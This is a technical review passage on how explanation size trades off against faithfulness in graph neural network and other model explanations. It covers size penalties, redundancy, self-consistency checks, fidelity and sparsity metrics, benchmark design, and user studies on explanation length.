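Accuracy fell only slightly when explanations were forced to be too small, so it was a poor way to detect the problem. The hundredfold increase in SMGNN's penalty lowered its accuracy from 89.9% to 86.8% on MNISTsp and from 79.2% to 77.9% on MUTAG. Cutting DIR's share of nodes on RBGV from 50% to 1% lowered its accuracy from 99.8% to 98.0%. RBGV requires counting, so a single node could not support 98% accuracy unless the choice of node itself conveyed the label.

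### Padding that changes with the random seed

GSAT had the opposite problem on SST2P, where the penalty was too weak. In every run, nearly all its scores were close to 1, so the explanation was the entire text. It passed EST every time but didn't show which parts of the text mattered. The same keep-rate and penalty weight were too strong on MUTAG, where GSAT selected individual atoms and failed the test most of the time.

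Partial padding, where an explanation includes some edges that the prediction does not need, is harder to notice. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied why the same self-explaining GNN gives different explanations after retraining with a new random seed. They trace both the disagreement and the inaccuracy of the explanations to these redundant edges, which they attribute to weak limits on size. When the penalty leaves room for more edges than the task requires, the loss hardly determines which extra edges get high scores, so the selection is largely random.

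*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, summarises two reasons why size penalties end up too weak. First, a single penalty has to suit graphs whose explanations should have different sizes. Second, people choose the penalty by validation accuracy, which favours weak penalties because missing edges hurt accuracy and extra edges seldom do.

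The later paper reuses the models from the redundancy study, which include ten per design, each with a different seed. Its results allow a rough comparison between one design without a size limit and two with a limit. GAT is an attention network trained only to classify. The table gives each method's explanation AUC and how much it varies across models.

| Method | Limit | BA-2Motifs | 3MR | Benzene | Mutagenicity |
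|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | none | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 97.3 ± 0.7 | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 91.7 ± 6.0 |
| SMGNN | size | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 97.0 ± 0.8 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 98.1 ± 0.4 |
| GSAT | information | 99.3 ± 0.5 | 98.4 ± 0.3 | 90.7 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.3 |

The Mutagenicity column supports the redundancy argument. GAT's average edge score there was 89%, compared with 20% for SMGNN, and GAT's AUC was lower and much more variable. On the other three datasets, SMGNN did about as well as GAT and varied about as much. SMGNN's penalty may have been too weak, since its average edge score on Benzene was still 47%, so these results do not refute the argument. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because GSAT had a higher average score on Benzene, at 57%, and ranked the edges better.

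Tai and colleagues conclude that redundancy is hard to eliminate and instead recommend an ensemble of several independently trained models, using the disagreement between them to identify unreliable edges. Five models require about five times as much computation as one. The method works well if the models rely on the same edges and their explanations differ only in which redundant edges they include. If the models rely on different edges, the combined explanation may not describe any one of them accurately, which is a problem for someone who plans to use only one model and needs to know which edges it relies on.

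Post-hoc explainers can give different explanations across seeds for reasons other than a weak size penalty, even when the GNN stays fixed. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) ran GNNExplainer five times on synthetic graphs and compared the six highest-scoring edges. Adding a term to align the embeddings, the GNN's internal representations, cut the average distance between runs from 4.39 to 2.13. It also cut PGExplainer's distance from 1.38 to 0.13. A size penalty can also cause such differences, as in the example where any two of the three edges were enough.

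Strong penalties can also cause disagreement between seeds in self-explaining GNNs, since a model trained with one seed may use green for "negative" while another uses violet. With a weak penalty, the important edges would probably stay the same across seeds and only the unimportant ones would change, whereas with a strong penalty even the important edges may change. Telling the two cases apart normally requires knowing which edges are important.

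### When a model explains its own explanation

One way to look for padding, using only a single model, is to feed the model's explanation of a graph back in as input and compare the new explanation with the first. If the two match, the model is self-consistent. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GSAT and SMGNN often fail this check on four datasets. Most of the changes were in edges that the reference explanations mark as unimportant, while the important edges kept roughly the same scores.

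An explanation is self-consistent if the extractor makes the same selection from it as from the full graph. The classifier then gets the same input both times and must give the same prediction. Tai and colleagues argue the converse, that an explanation that preserves the prediction should also be self-consistent. But different selections can lead to the same prediction, so an explanation can preserve the prediction without being self-consistent.

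The check is little help in detecting codes or extreme padding. A model that selects the green node from a negative graph could select it again when given only that node. A model that scores every edge 1 gets the whole graph back unchanged and scores every edge 1 again.

Tai and colleagues also use self-consistency in training. After normal training, they freeze the part of the model that computes node representations and fine-tune the rest with an extra loss equal to the difference between the first and second explanations. In an example with five separately trained SMGNNs, the original explanations differed and often included irrelevant structures. After fine-tuning, the explanations were more alike and closer to the human annotations.

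*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* explains that edge scores change on the second pass because the first explanation lowers the weights of many edges, which changes the node representations. Some scores barely change, and the paper suggests that these depend on features of the edge's own two nodes. Other scores depend mainly on the edge's surroundings and change with them. The paper divides edges into those with stable high scores, those with stable low scores, and those whose scores depend on context.

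In this account, a stronger size penalty first pushes unimportant edges towards stable low scores. If the penalty becomes too strong, important edges also lose their stable high scores. The paper supports this with a proposition about a total budget for edge scores, but the proposition is too loose to be very informative. For the scores to meet the budget with 90% probability, the proposition sets it at more than 1.5 per context-driven edge, although no edge can score more than 1.

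In one experiment, researchers trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with different penalty strengths. For each edge, they compared the change in its score on the second pass with the average change in its neighbours' scores. A high correlation between the two suggests that an edge's score depends on its surroundings.

| Penalty strength | Accuracy | Which edges changed with their surroundings |
|---|---|---|
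| Weaker settings | 95–97% | mainly unimportant edges |
| 0.5 | about 93% | important edges much more than before |
| 1 | 81% | important edges, in some measures more than unimportant ones |

This is the most direct evidence of a transition from a tolerable penalty to a harmful one, but it covers one method on one synthetic dataset, where the important edges form a small, known motif. The correlation does not measure how much the scores changed. The edges of a motif are neighbours, so a strong penalty could lower all their scores slightly on the second pass, producing changes that are small but highly correlated.

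Accuracy dropped at about the same time as the important edges began to respond to their surroundings, or later, so the drop was some warning on this dataset. On RBGV, however, DIR remained 98% accurate while using a code. The GNN design may explain the difference, since a code is easier to learn when information from the whole graph reaches every node.

### Removing padding after training

The same paper uses instability to correct explanations without retraining. Its method, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of each edge in proportion to how much it changed on the second pass. If $m_i$ is the first score and $\Delta_i$ the size of the change, the new score is

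$$\tilde m_i=\max\big(0,\;(1-\eta\,\Delta_i)\,m_i\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an unimportant edge scores 0.9 on the first pass and 0.4 on the second, while an important one scores 0.8 and then 0.75. With $\eta=0.5$, the new scores are about 0.68 and 0.78, so the important edge moves ahead. Any $\eta$ above about 0.24 would reverse their order.

The researchers applied this to four self-explaining designs on four datasets, and the AUC against the reference edges rose in all 16 cases. The largest gain was for GAT on Benzene, from 83.5 to 87.4, while GSAT rose from 90.7 to 92.2 on the same dataset. The second pass added only 4–6% to the running time. Combining the method with an ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone, which suggests that the two find partly different errors.

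Tests of sufficiency gave mixed results, which shows a general problem with judging padded explanations. On Mutagenicity, GAT's original explanations changed the prediction for only 0.4% of molecules, but their average edge score was 89%. After Self-Denoising, the prediction changed for 1.2% of molecules and the average edge score was 74%. The original explanations were more sufficient largely because they left out so little.

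Self-Denoising only lowers scores, so it can remove padding that a weak penalty let through but cannot restore a reason that a strong penalty removed. It also would not affect the green node if the model selected that node on both passes.

### Is there a safe middle range?

In BA-2Motifs, the true explanation for each graph is a single motif of about the same size, so one size penalty seems able to discourage most other edges without removing the motif. Accuracy stayed between 95% and 97% across the weaker penalty settings in the sweep.

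On RBGV, no positive value of $\lambda$ is safe. In a graph with 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, an explanation that guarantees the positive label needs 41 blue nodes. SMGNN's penalty for showing them is 41 times its penalty for showing the violet node. If both solutions predict perfectly, the violet-node code has the lower loss for every positive $\lambda$, and weakening the penalty only narrows the gap. A model may still avoid the code because its extractor cannot represent it or because training ends at a different solution. Azzolin and colleagues give the second reason for the models that did not fail, and they note that the person training the model does not control where training ends.

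Real datasets probably fall between these cases, and the right penalty strength will differ between datasets. It is hard to find without reference explanations. Validation accuracy is the usual guide, but it barely changes when explanations include irrelevant parts, and it can stay high when the model uses its selection as a code for the label. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* uses validation accuracy to choose the strength of Self-Denoising, after briefly retraining the classifier on the corrected explanations. Accuracy rises at moderate strengths and falls at high ones. The fall can show that the correction has removed too much, but only if the original explanation contained the real reasons for the prediction.

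Training the model at several penalty strengths and recording both the average explanation size and the EST rejection ratio would be more informative than using either measure alone. Size would reveal explanations that cover the whole graph, and the rejection ratio would reveal most codes. The best candidates would be the smallest explanations that still pass EST, such as SMGNN's emotional words on SST2P. Azzolin and colleagues report the rejection ratio at only one strength for each naturally trained model, so their results do not show how often a strength that produces such explanations exists. Like prime implicant explanations, these explanations could also leave out redundant causes, such as two of a molecule's three NO₂ groups.

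## How is compactness traded against faithfulness in evaluations?

Researchers usually score explanation methods on both the size and the faithfulness of their explanations. The result depends on how they measure each, the size at which they compare the methods, and what they count as a correct explanation. Each of these choices can bias the comparison towards small explanations from the start.

### Measures of size and faithfulness

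In their survey of GNN explainers, Yuan and colleagues define sparsity as the share of the input that an explanation leaves out. For a hard mask that keeps $|m|$ of $n$ parts,

$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{|m|}{n}.$$

This doesn't work for a soft mask, which may leave nothing out entirely. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) instead converts the scores $a_i$ into shares and computes their entropy:

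$$p_i=\frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j|a_j|},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

The entropy is 0 when one part has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ parts have the same weight. By this definition, an explanation with equal scores is complex "even if it is faithful".

For faithfulness, Yuan and colleagues use two measures. Let $f$ be the probability of the predicted class and $S$ the selected parts:

$$\text{Fid}^+=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }S),\qquad \text{Fid}^-=f(x)-f(S\text{ alone}).$$

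A high Fid⁺ indicates necessity and a low Fid⁻ indicates sufficiency.

Effective complexity, from *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020), combines size and faithfulness. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the expected loss below a tolerance $\epsilon$ when the other features vary:

$$k^*=\min\big\{k:\;\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x_{S_k},Z))\big]<\epsilon\big\}.$$

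Here $S_k$ contains the top $k$ features and $Z$ is a random draw of the rest.

Suppose the earlier model, whose output of 1 came from one large feature (0.5) and ten small ones (0.05 each), also has nine features that contribute nothing. An explanation that selects only the large feature has a sparsity of 0.95, an entropy of 0, and a Fid⁺ and Fid⁻ of 0.5 each. An explanation that scores every feature by its true contribution has an entropy of 1.84, so it does worse on entropy even though it is accurate. If omitted features contribute zero and the loss is the absolute error, the effective complexity is 7 at a tolerance of 0.25 and 1 at a tolerance of 0.55.

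In this model, Fid⁺ and Fid⁻ always sum to 1, so they rank explanations identically. When a prediction has redundant reasons, the two rankings can differ. For example, "awful" alone in the restaurant review scores 0 on both, which is a perfect score for sufficiency (Fid⁻) and the worst for necessity (Fid⁺).

Fid⁻ can also be negative. On a set of tweets, SubgraphX averaged −0.11, meaning that the GNN was more confident when given only the explanation. Yuan and colleagues treat lower values as better, but a value of 0 would indicate a closer match to the original prediction. An explanation could score below 0 by leaving out evidence against the prediction, so the measure can favour one-sided explanations.

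### Comparing explanations of different sizes

Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing methods at the same sparsity, since removing more of the input usually changes the prediction more. To draw a fidelity–sparsity curve, a researcher ranks the parts of the input by importance, keeps the top 5%, 10% and so on, and plots the fidelity at each level.

Which of two methods scores higher can change along the curve. Suppose method A finds the large feature but ranks the other nineteen at random, as could happen if an L1 penalty had set them all to zero. Method B finds all eleven relevant features but ranks those eleven at random. The table gives the average output from the features kept, which in this model equals Fid⁺.

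| Features kept | Sparsity | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A is ahead up to seven features and B from eight to nineteen, so results reported at only one sparsity level could favor either.

Some researchers average over several sizes, which Subhash and colleagues describe as a way to avoid an arbitrary cut-off. But the result still depends on which sizes are chosen. Averaged over all twenty sizes, A and B both score 0.75. *BAGEL*, a benchmark for GNN explainers, averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the input. With twenty features, the last four cuts give A an average of 0.59 and B an average of 0.39. Most of the cuts are small, so the average favours a method that finds one strong reason early over one that finds all the reasons.

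### What benchmarks count as the right answer

The five synthetic datasets in Yuan and colleagues' survey all contain small, connected planted motifs: a five-node house or cycle, a six-node cycle, or a nine-node grid. A method that can return only small connected subgraphs is at no disadvantage on such data. High scores are good evidence that the method can find motifs, but they can't show that its assumptions are harmless when a prediction depends on a large or scattered part of the graph.

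Scoring explanations by accuracy can add to the problem. If a motif has 6 of a graph's 100 edges, an explanation that selects no edges is 94% accurate. *BAGEL* notes that accuracy is too optimistic for small explanations and reports precision and recall instead.

A GNN may not use a planted motif at all, so *BAGEL* adds decoy edges instead. It takes nodes that a GNN classifies wrongly, connects each one to training nodes that share its true label, and retrains the GNN. If the GNN now classifies a node correctly, the added edges probably made the difference, so a good explanation should include them. This gives better evidence of what the model uses, but the decoy edges all meet at the node being explained, so the correct explanation is still a connected subgraph.

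Fixed sizes cause a different problem, which *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu et al., 2024) illustrates with two molecules. The task is to detect at least one NO₂ group. Nitrobenzene has one such group, and p-dinitrobenzene has two. Ignoring hydrogen atoms, the bonds inside these groups make up 2 of 9 bonds in the first molecule and 4 of 12 in the second. An explanation limited to 25% of the bonds can include the whole group in nitrobenzene, but it must omit at least one of the four relevant bonds in p-dinitrobenzene. An explanation limited to two bonds would omit half of them.

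Many evaluations also reward compactness itself. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of document-processing models, uses effective complexity, entropy and the share of features whose scores exceed a small threshold. It states that explanations concentrated on fewer features are generally preferred. A method therefore scores worse on these measures when it correctly reports that a model relied on many features.

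Other benchmarks, including the star graphs, handwritten digits and coloured-node counts in earlier sections, have larger or more varied answers. In BAMultiShapes, the label depends on whether a graph contains exactly two of three motifs (a house, a wheel and a grid). The evidence therefore varies in size and can be in separate parts of the graph.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, used this dataset and three others to compare explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. On BAMultiShapes, one model was 96% accurate, but its explanations and the random subgraphs had identical average scores on all three faithfulness measures. GISST, Lin and colleagues' method that penalises size during training, had a Fid⁻ of 0.20 and a Fid⁺ of 0.42, compared with 0.27 and 0.39 for random subgraphs. These differences are small given the variation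 between runs.

Some explanations also did no better than random on BA-2Motifs, where each graph has a single motif, so it isn't clear that scattered motifs are the cause. A random baseline of equal size is still useful, as results on a set of mutagenicity molecules show. One model scored a perfect 0.00 on a measure of unfaithfulness there, but so did its random subgraphs.

### Faithfulness measures that disagree

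Azzolin and colleagues show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that most faithfulness measures follow one template. Each measure is defined by the changes it allows to the graph and how it quantifies the resulting change in output. They prove that for some models and graphs, allowing different changes can move an explanation's score across its entire range.

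They also compared three GNNs on a synthetic motif dataset. When the test could replace the rest of the graph with parts of another graph, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT 78. When the test only deleted edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. The top two models also swapped places on graphs from a different distribution. The gaps were two or three points, about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversals are weaker evidence than the proof.

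Their result on necessity is more serious because it affects measures in common use. Suppose only one edge in an explanation matters. Deleting the whole explanation removes that edge no matter how many irrelevant edges are included, so adding them doesn't change Fid⁺. A variant that deletes each edge with probability 0.3 has the same flaw, since it removes the important edge 30% of the time regardless of the explanation's size.

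Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. If an explanation has one important edge, deleting three edges removes it 30% of the time when the explanation has ten edges, but only 10% of the time when it has thirty. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the older measure rose only from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

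The new measure can penalise relevant edges too. Suppose a GNN classifies graphs by whether red edges outnumber blue ones, and a graph has sixty red edges and forty blue. With a budget of thirty deletions, an explanation that lists only the red edges gets a perfect necessity score, because removing any thirty of them reverses the majority. If the explanation also lists the blue edges, which the GNN has to count as well, random deletions remove both colours and reverse the majority less than 1% of the time, so the more complete explanation scores almost zero.

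All these tests also have to run the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Yuan and colleagues' results on BA-2Motifs suggest how much this can matter. Each explanation in the table keeps 30% of the graph.

| Method | Fid⁺ (higher is better) | Fid⁻ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| PGExplainer | 0.11 | 0.02 |
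| SubgraphX | 0.86 | 0.07 |

PGExplainer did best on sufficiency, but removing what it selected changed the prediction much less than removing random parts of the graph, which cut the predicted probability by almost half. Some of the random removals would have broken the motif, but the probability may also have fallen because the GNN is sensitive to any damage to the graph. If so, that sensitivity accounts for part of every score in the table.

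The problem varies along the fidelity–sparsity curve. At a sparsity of 0.9, Fid⁻ is computed by running the model on a tenth of the graph, and Fid⁺ by running it on the other nine tenths. At a sparsity of 0.1, these fractions are swapped. *BAGEL* reduces the problem for node features by drawing replacement values from the dataset instead of using zeros, though the resulting combinations may still be unusual.

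### Does compactness have to cost faithfulness?

Subhash and colleagues explain that faithfulness and compactness seem likely to conflict when a model is too complex to understand, because an explanation that reproduces more of the model's behaviour will also be harder to understand. They cite a proposal to judge explanations along the whole curve from maximum faithfulness to minimum complexity. A simple model avoids the conflict because it can serve as its own explanation.

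In one fairly direct test, Azzolin and colleagues modified several self-explaining GNNs so that everything outside the explanation got a score of exactly zero, which prevents the classifier from using weak signals from the rest of the graph.

| Model and dataset | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGE, BAMultiShapes | 33 | 46 | 96 | 97 |
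| RAGE, BBBP molecules | 33 | 46 | 82 | 84 |
| LECI, LBAPcore molecules | 43 | 24 | 71 | 72 |
| LECI, SST2 texts | 26 | 18 | 83 | 83 |
| GSAT, LBAPcore molecules | 40 | 28 | 70 | 71 |
| GSAT, SST2 texts | 22 | 17 | 79 | 80 |

Exact zeros made RAGE more faithful but made LECI and GSAT less faithful on LBAPcore and SST2. On those two datasets, the original explanations tended to score the whole graph nearly equally. An ordinary GNN that used the whole graph was about as accurate as these models, so there may be no small subgraph worth selecting. This is consistent with compactness reducing faithfulness when the evidence is spread out, but the models and datasets also differ in other ways. On a synthetic motif dataset, exact zeros also cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53%, which Azzolin and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training with them.

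Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, argue that an explanation can be both small and completely faithful even when the model uses many features. They study decisions based on tabular data, such as loan applications, and compare each person with a reference, such as the typical values for people who received the opposite decision. Their Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) has two main versions. If $x$ is the person, $r$ the reference and 1 the decision to explain,

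$$\text{SEV}^+=\min\{|S|:f(x_S,r_{\text{rest}})=1\},\qquad \text{SEV}^-=\min\{|S|:f(r_S,x_{\text{rest}})=0\}.$$

In the paper's example, a model rates an applicant as high-risk. She rents her home, left education after high school and wants to borrow more than $10,000. The reference person has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a smaller loan. Giving the reference person the larger loan is enough to make the rating high-risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Changing the applicant's rating to low-risk requires a smaller loan and a change to either her housing or her education, so SEV⁻ is 2.

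On a German credit dataset with 20 features, three ordinary non-sparse models had an average SEV⁺ between 1.00 and 1.10 and an average SEV⁻ between 1.58 and 1.74. On an income-prediction dataset, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty set 88% of its weights to zero and had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95, only slightly lower than the 2.30 for a version with almost no zero weights. Some averages were higher, such as an SEV⁻ of about 4 on a home-loan dataset.

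These explanations faithfully describe what would change a decision, but they do not list everything the model used. SEV⁺ is the size of the smallest sufficient explanation when missing features take reference values, so it can also leave out redundant reasons. A low SEV therefore shows that a few features are enough to change or reproduce a decision, but a short list of attributions could still be incomplete.

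Sun and colleagues also compared SEV⁻ with LIME and SHAP, which both score features. For a seven-feature model that predicts reoffending, they replaced features with reference values in the order of each method's scores. Reversing a prediction took about half the features, more than SEV⁻ required. But SEV⁻ is by definition the smallest number of replacements that reverses the prediction, so no ranking could have needed fewer.

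Even this narrower question may have no short answer. When Sun and colleagues ruled out changes to age and gender in a linear model of reoffending, 34% of the predictions could not be reversed by any combination of other changes. Training the model to have a low SEV cut that share to about 3%, while accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. This training made decisions easier to reverse by changing the model, rather than finding better explanations for the original decisions.

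For image heatmaps, the evidence comes from Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*. They compared ten ways of scoring pixels for a vision transformer, an image classifier that divides a picture into patches and uses attention to combine them. Compactness was the share of pixels with scores below 5% of the maximum. To measure fidelity, they blurred pixels from least to most important, then from most to least, and calculated the area between the two curves of the class score. These are six of the ten methods:

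| Method | Compactness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| CDAM, the method they introduced | 0.88 | 632 |
| Smooth CDAM | 0.75 | 827 |
| Input × gradient | 0.88 | 439 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.80 | −4 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 643 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.48 | 643 |

Brocki and colleagues call the two qualities "orthogonal". The correlation between them across all ten methods is about −0.1, which supports that description, although three of the ten are versions of CDAM.

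The measures may explain part of this, because fidelity depends only on how the scores rank the pixels, while compactness depends on the size of the scores. Squaring every score while keeping its sign would reduce a score of 0.2 of the maximum to 0.04, which counts toward compactness, but the fidelity test would still blur the pixels in the same order. As described, the compactness measure also counts strongly negative scores as near zero, although they mark evidence against the class.

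A weak correlation across methods also doesn't rule out a trade-off. SmoothGrad's heatmaps are compact and inaccurate, but this is little evidence of how accurate the best compact heatmap could be. Within the CDAM family, averaging over small random changes raised fidelity from 632 to 827 and lowered compactness from 0.88 to 0.75, as we would expect from a trade-off. On a second test of correctness, which does use the size of the scores, averaging made almost no difference.

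### Choosing a size for each input

An evaluation can set a required level of faithfulness and let the size of the explanation vary, rather than compare explanations at a common size. Effective complexity does this, as do Zorro's target of 98% and Fong and colleagues' search for the smallest mask that preserves an image's score. The designer still has to choose the required level, and in the twenty-feature example a looser tolerance reduced the answer from seven features to one.

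EiG-Search chooses the size without a tolerance. It first scores each edge by how much the predicted probability falls when that edge alone is removed. It then considers the top two edges, the top three and so on, up to all but one, and selects the subgraph with the highest value of

$$\text{Fid}^+-\text{Fid}^-=f(S)-f(G\setminus S).$$

The original prediction cancels out, so the method searches for a subgraph that gives the class a high probability on its own, while the rest of the graph gives it a low one. The number of model runs grows linearly with the number of edges. On mutagenicity molecules, an explanation took 0.14 seconds on average, compared with 420 seconds for SubgraphX.

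This criterion has no built-in preference for tiny explanations. In the twenty-feature example, its value is 0 for the large feature alone and rises to 1 when the selection includes all eleven relevant features. Adding irrelevant features does not raise it further, and when selections tie, EiG-Search keeps the smaller one.

Lu and colleagues found that EiG-Search had the highest fidelity on every dataset in their main comparison, but they measured fidelity with the same formula that the search maximises. Adding the search to five other explainers also improved those explainers' scores. For a given ranking of edges, the best-scoring size must score at least as well as any fixed size in the search, so the improvement doesn't show that the chosen sizes reflect how much of the graph the model uses.

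The ranking step can also fail when reasons are redundant, just as scoring words one at a time failed with "awful" and "dreadful". If a classifier detects NO₂ groups perfectly, every bond in p-dinitrobenzene scores zero, because removing any one bond leaves at least one group intact. The criterion would favour showing both groups over showing one, but the search considers only subgraphs made of the top-ranked edges, and the ranking is arbitrary when all the scores are tied. A real GNN's probability may fall slightly when one group breaks, which could be enough to rank the right bonds first.

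## Do shorter explanations help the people who read them?

Researchers score compact explanations higher largely because they believe that people understand them better. User studies have tested this belief in different ways, measuring whether people like an explanation, can use it to predict what the model will do, can use it to catch the model's errors, or rely on the model to the right degree. A length that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

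### Which explanations people like

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told students about an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how many aliens had each disease. Fewer chose the single disease as the pair of diseases became more likely, but over a third still did when the pair was ten times as likely. As a group, they chose as if the simpler explanation started with odds of about four to one in its favour. A later experiment showed that people can overcome this preference when the probabilities clearly favour the complex explanation.

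The preference for simple explanations also depends on what needs explaining. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults and found that the preference was strongest when the effects were independent of each other, but that it reversed under another causal structure. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes seven experiments with 2,820 people, in which the preference often shrank or reversed once people had statistics about the causes. Lim and Oppenheimer's *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (2020) found that people expect complex events to have complex explanations.

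Studies of AI explanations also suggest that people prefer a middle length. *Explainable agency* (2024) found that people preferred more complex explanations up to a point, but not the most complex one. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied explanations that score a scene by the objects, or concepts, in it, such as a bed or a sofa. Participants saw how many of the model's predictions each length explained correctly, then chose the length they preferred. The most popular length was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Another 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for the shortest option, 4.

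### Guessing a label from part of a review

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested length directly with LimitedInk, a text model with the same two-network design as the beer-rating system. To select $k$ words, LimitedInk draws $k$ Gumbel-softmax samples, each pointing to roughly one word, and sets each word's mask value to its highest value in any sample. Two samples can point to the same word, so LimitedInk sorts the mask values and penalises their distance from a list of $n-k$ zeros followed by $k$ ones. It also uses a continuity penalty.

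Shen and colleagues trained separate versions of a model to keep 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text. On film reviews, the best version kept 50% and had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a classifier given the full text.

They then took 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly and showed crowd workers only the selected words. Ellipses of random length filled the gaps so workers could not tell how long the review was. The workers guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Of 200 recruits, 110 took part. Each assignment contained five reviews, one at each explanation length, and no worker saw the same review twice. For comparison, other workers saw random selections with as many words and separate runs as a typical LimitedInk selection.

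When workers saw 10% of the text, they guessed correctly 61% of the time from words LimitedInk selected and 63% from random words. The table gives their F1 scores for the other lengths.

| Share of text shown | Negative reviews, LimitedInk | Negative reviews, random words | Positive reviews, LimitedInk | Positive reviews, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
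| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

LimitedInk's selections had their largest advantage over random words at 40% of the text, and accuracy levelled off at about that length. Most earlier studies of the same reviews had kept only 10–30%. Shen and colleagues plot the confidence ratings without tabulating them, but report that very short selections did not make workers more confident than random words did.

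The result at 10% shows no benefit from the selection, but it is only weak evidence of harm. Workers completed 1,169 assignments, which gives roughly 600 guesses per condition at each length, so a two-point gap could easily be chance. The significant difference reported in the paper (p = 0.02) is in the average label workers gave, not in how often they were right.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to length alone. The explanations of each length came from a separately trained model, and the 10% version may have chosen words that its classifier could use but people could not, as with the codes in self-explaining GNNs. The strongest 10% of the words from the 50% version might have been more useful. Since the model had classified every review in the study correctly, workers could also succeed by judging the sentiment themselves, without learning anything about the model.

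### Predicting what a model will do

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether shorter concept explanations help people predict a model's output. They gave each of 125 people either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or a set of example images. People in the concept groups marked which concepts they saw in an image, and a computer used their marks to calculate which of four scene types the explanation favoured.

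| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| 10 example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

In this study, shorter explanations saved time and made the concepts easier to recognise, but hardly affected the accuracy of people's predictions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites the study for the claim that accuracy is highest with 8 concepts. However, the lead is less than two points, and individual scores had a standard deviation of over 20 points. The study also used only images for which the explanation gives the model's answer when every concept is marked correctly, so it left out cases in which a short explanation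 fails because it omits something.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence for brevity. In the first of its four experiments, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices in New York, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, with its coefficients visible or hidden. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, and those who saw all eight coefficients were worst. A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result. But the two-feature explanation was complete, because that model used only two features. The experiments therefore support using simpler models, but provide little evidence about whether it helps to show people only two of the eight features a model uses.

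### Different explanations for different tasks

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to predict which explanations would help with which task. Each simulated user was a small decision tree that learned the task from ten examples. One version imitated someone with limited attention by using only the two largest feature scores when adding up a prediction.

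The researchers compared four kinds of explanation. One was designed only to be as faithful as possible. The other three were as faithful as possible while also being sparse (few nonzero scores), robust (similar scores for similar inputs), or both. The researchers then tested the predictions on people, who each made 30 decisions about the health of aliens, which were fictional so that prior knowledge could not help.

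| Task | Best explanation for simulated users | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a forbidden feature was used | faithful | faithful beat all the others |
| Tell whether a score rises or falls when one input changes | robust | robust clearly beat only sparse |
| Predict the output | faithful or sparse | no clear difference between those two |
| Predict the output under time pressure | sparse | no clear differences overall, but sparse beat faithful among the top half |

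Of the 17 differences that the simulations predicted, 7 were statistically significant among all 156 participants and 13 among the top-scoring half of each group. The second figure is less convincing than it looks because groups had only about ten people each, and removing the low scorers reduces the variation within a group, which makes differences between groups look more reliable.

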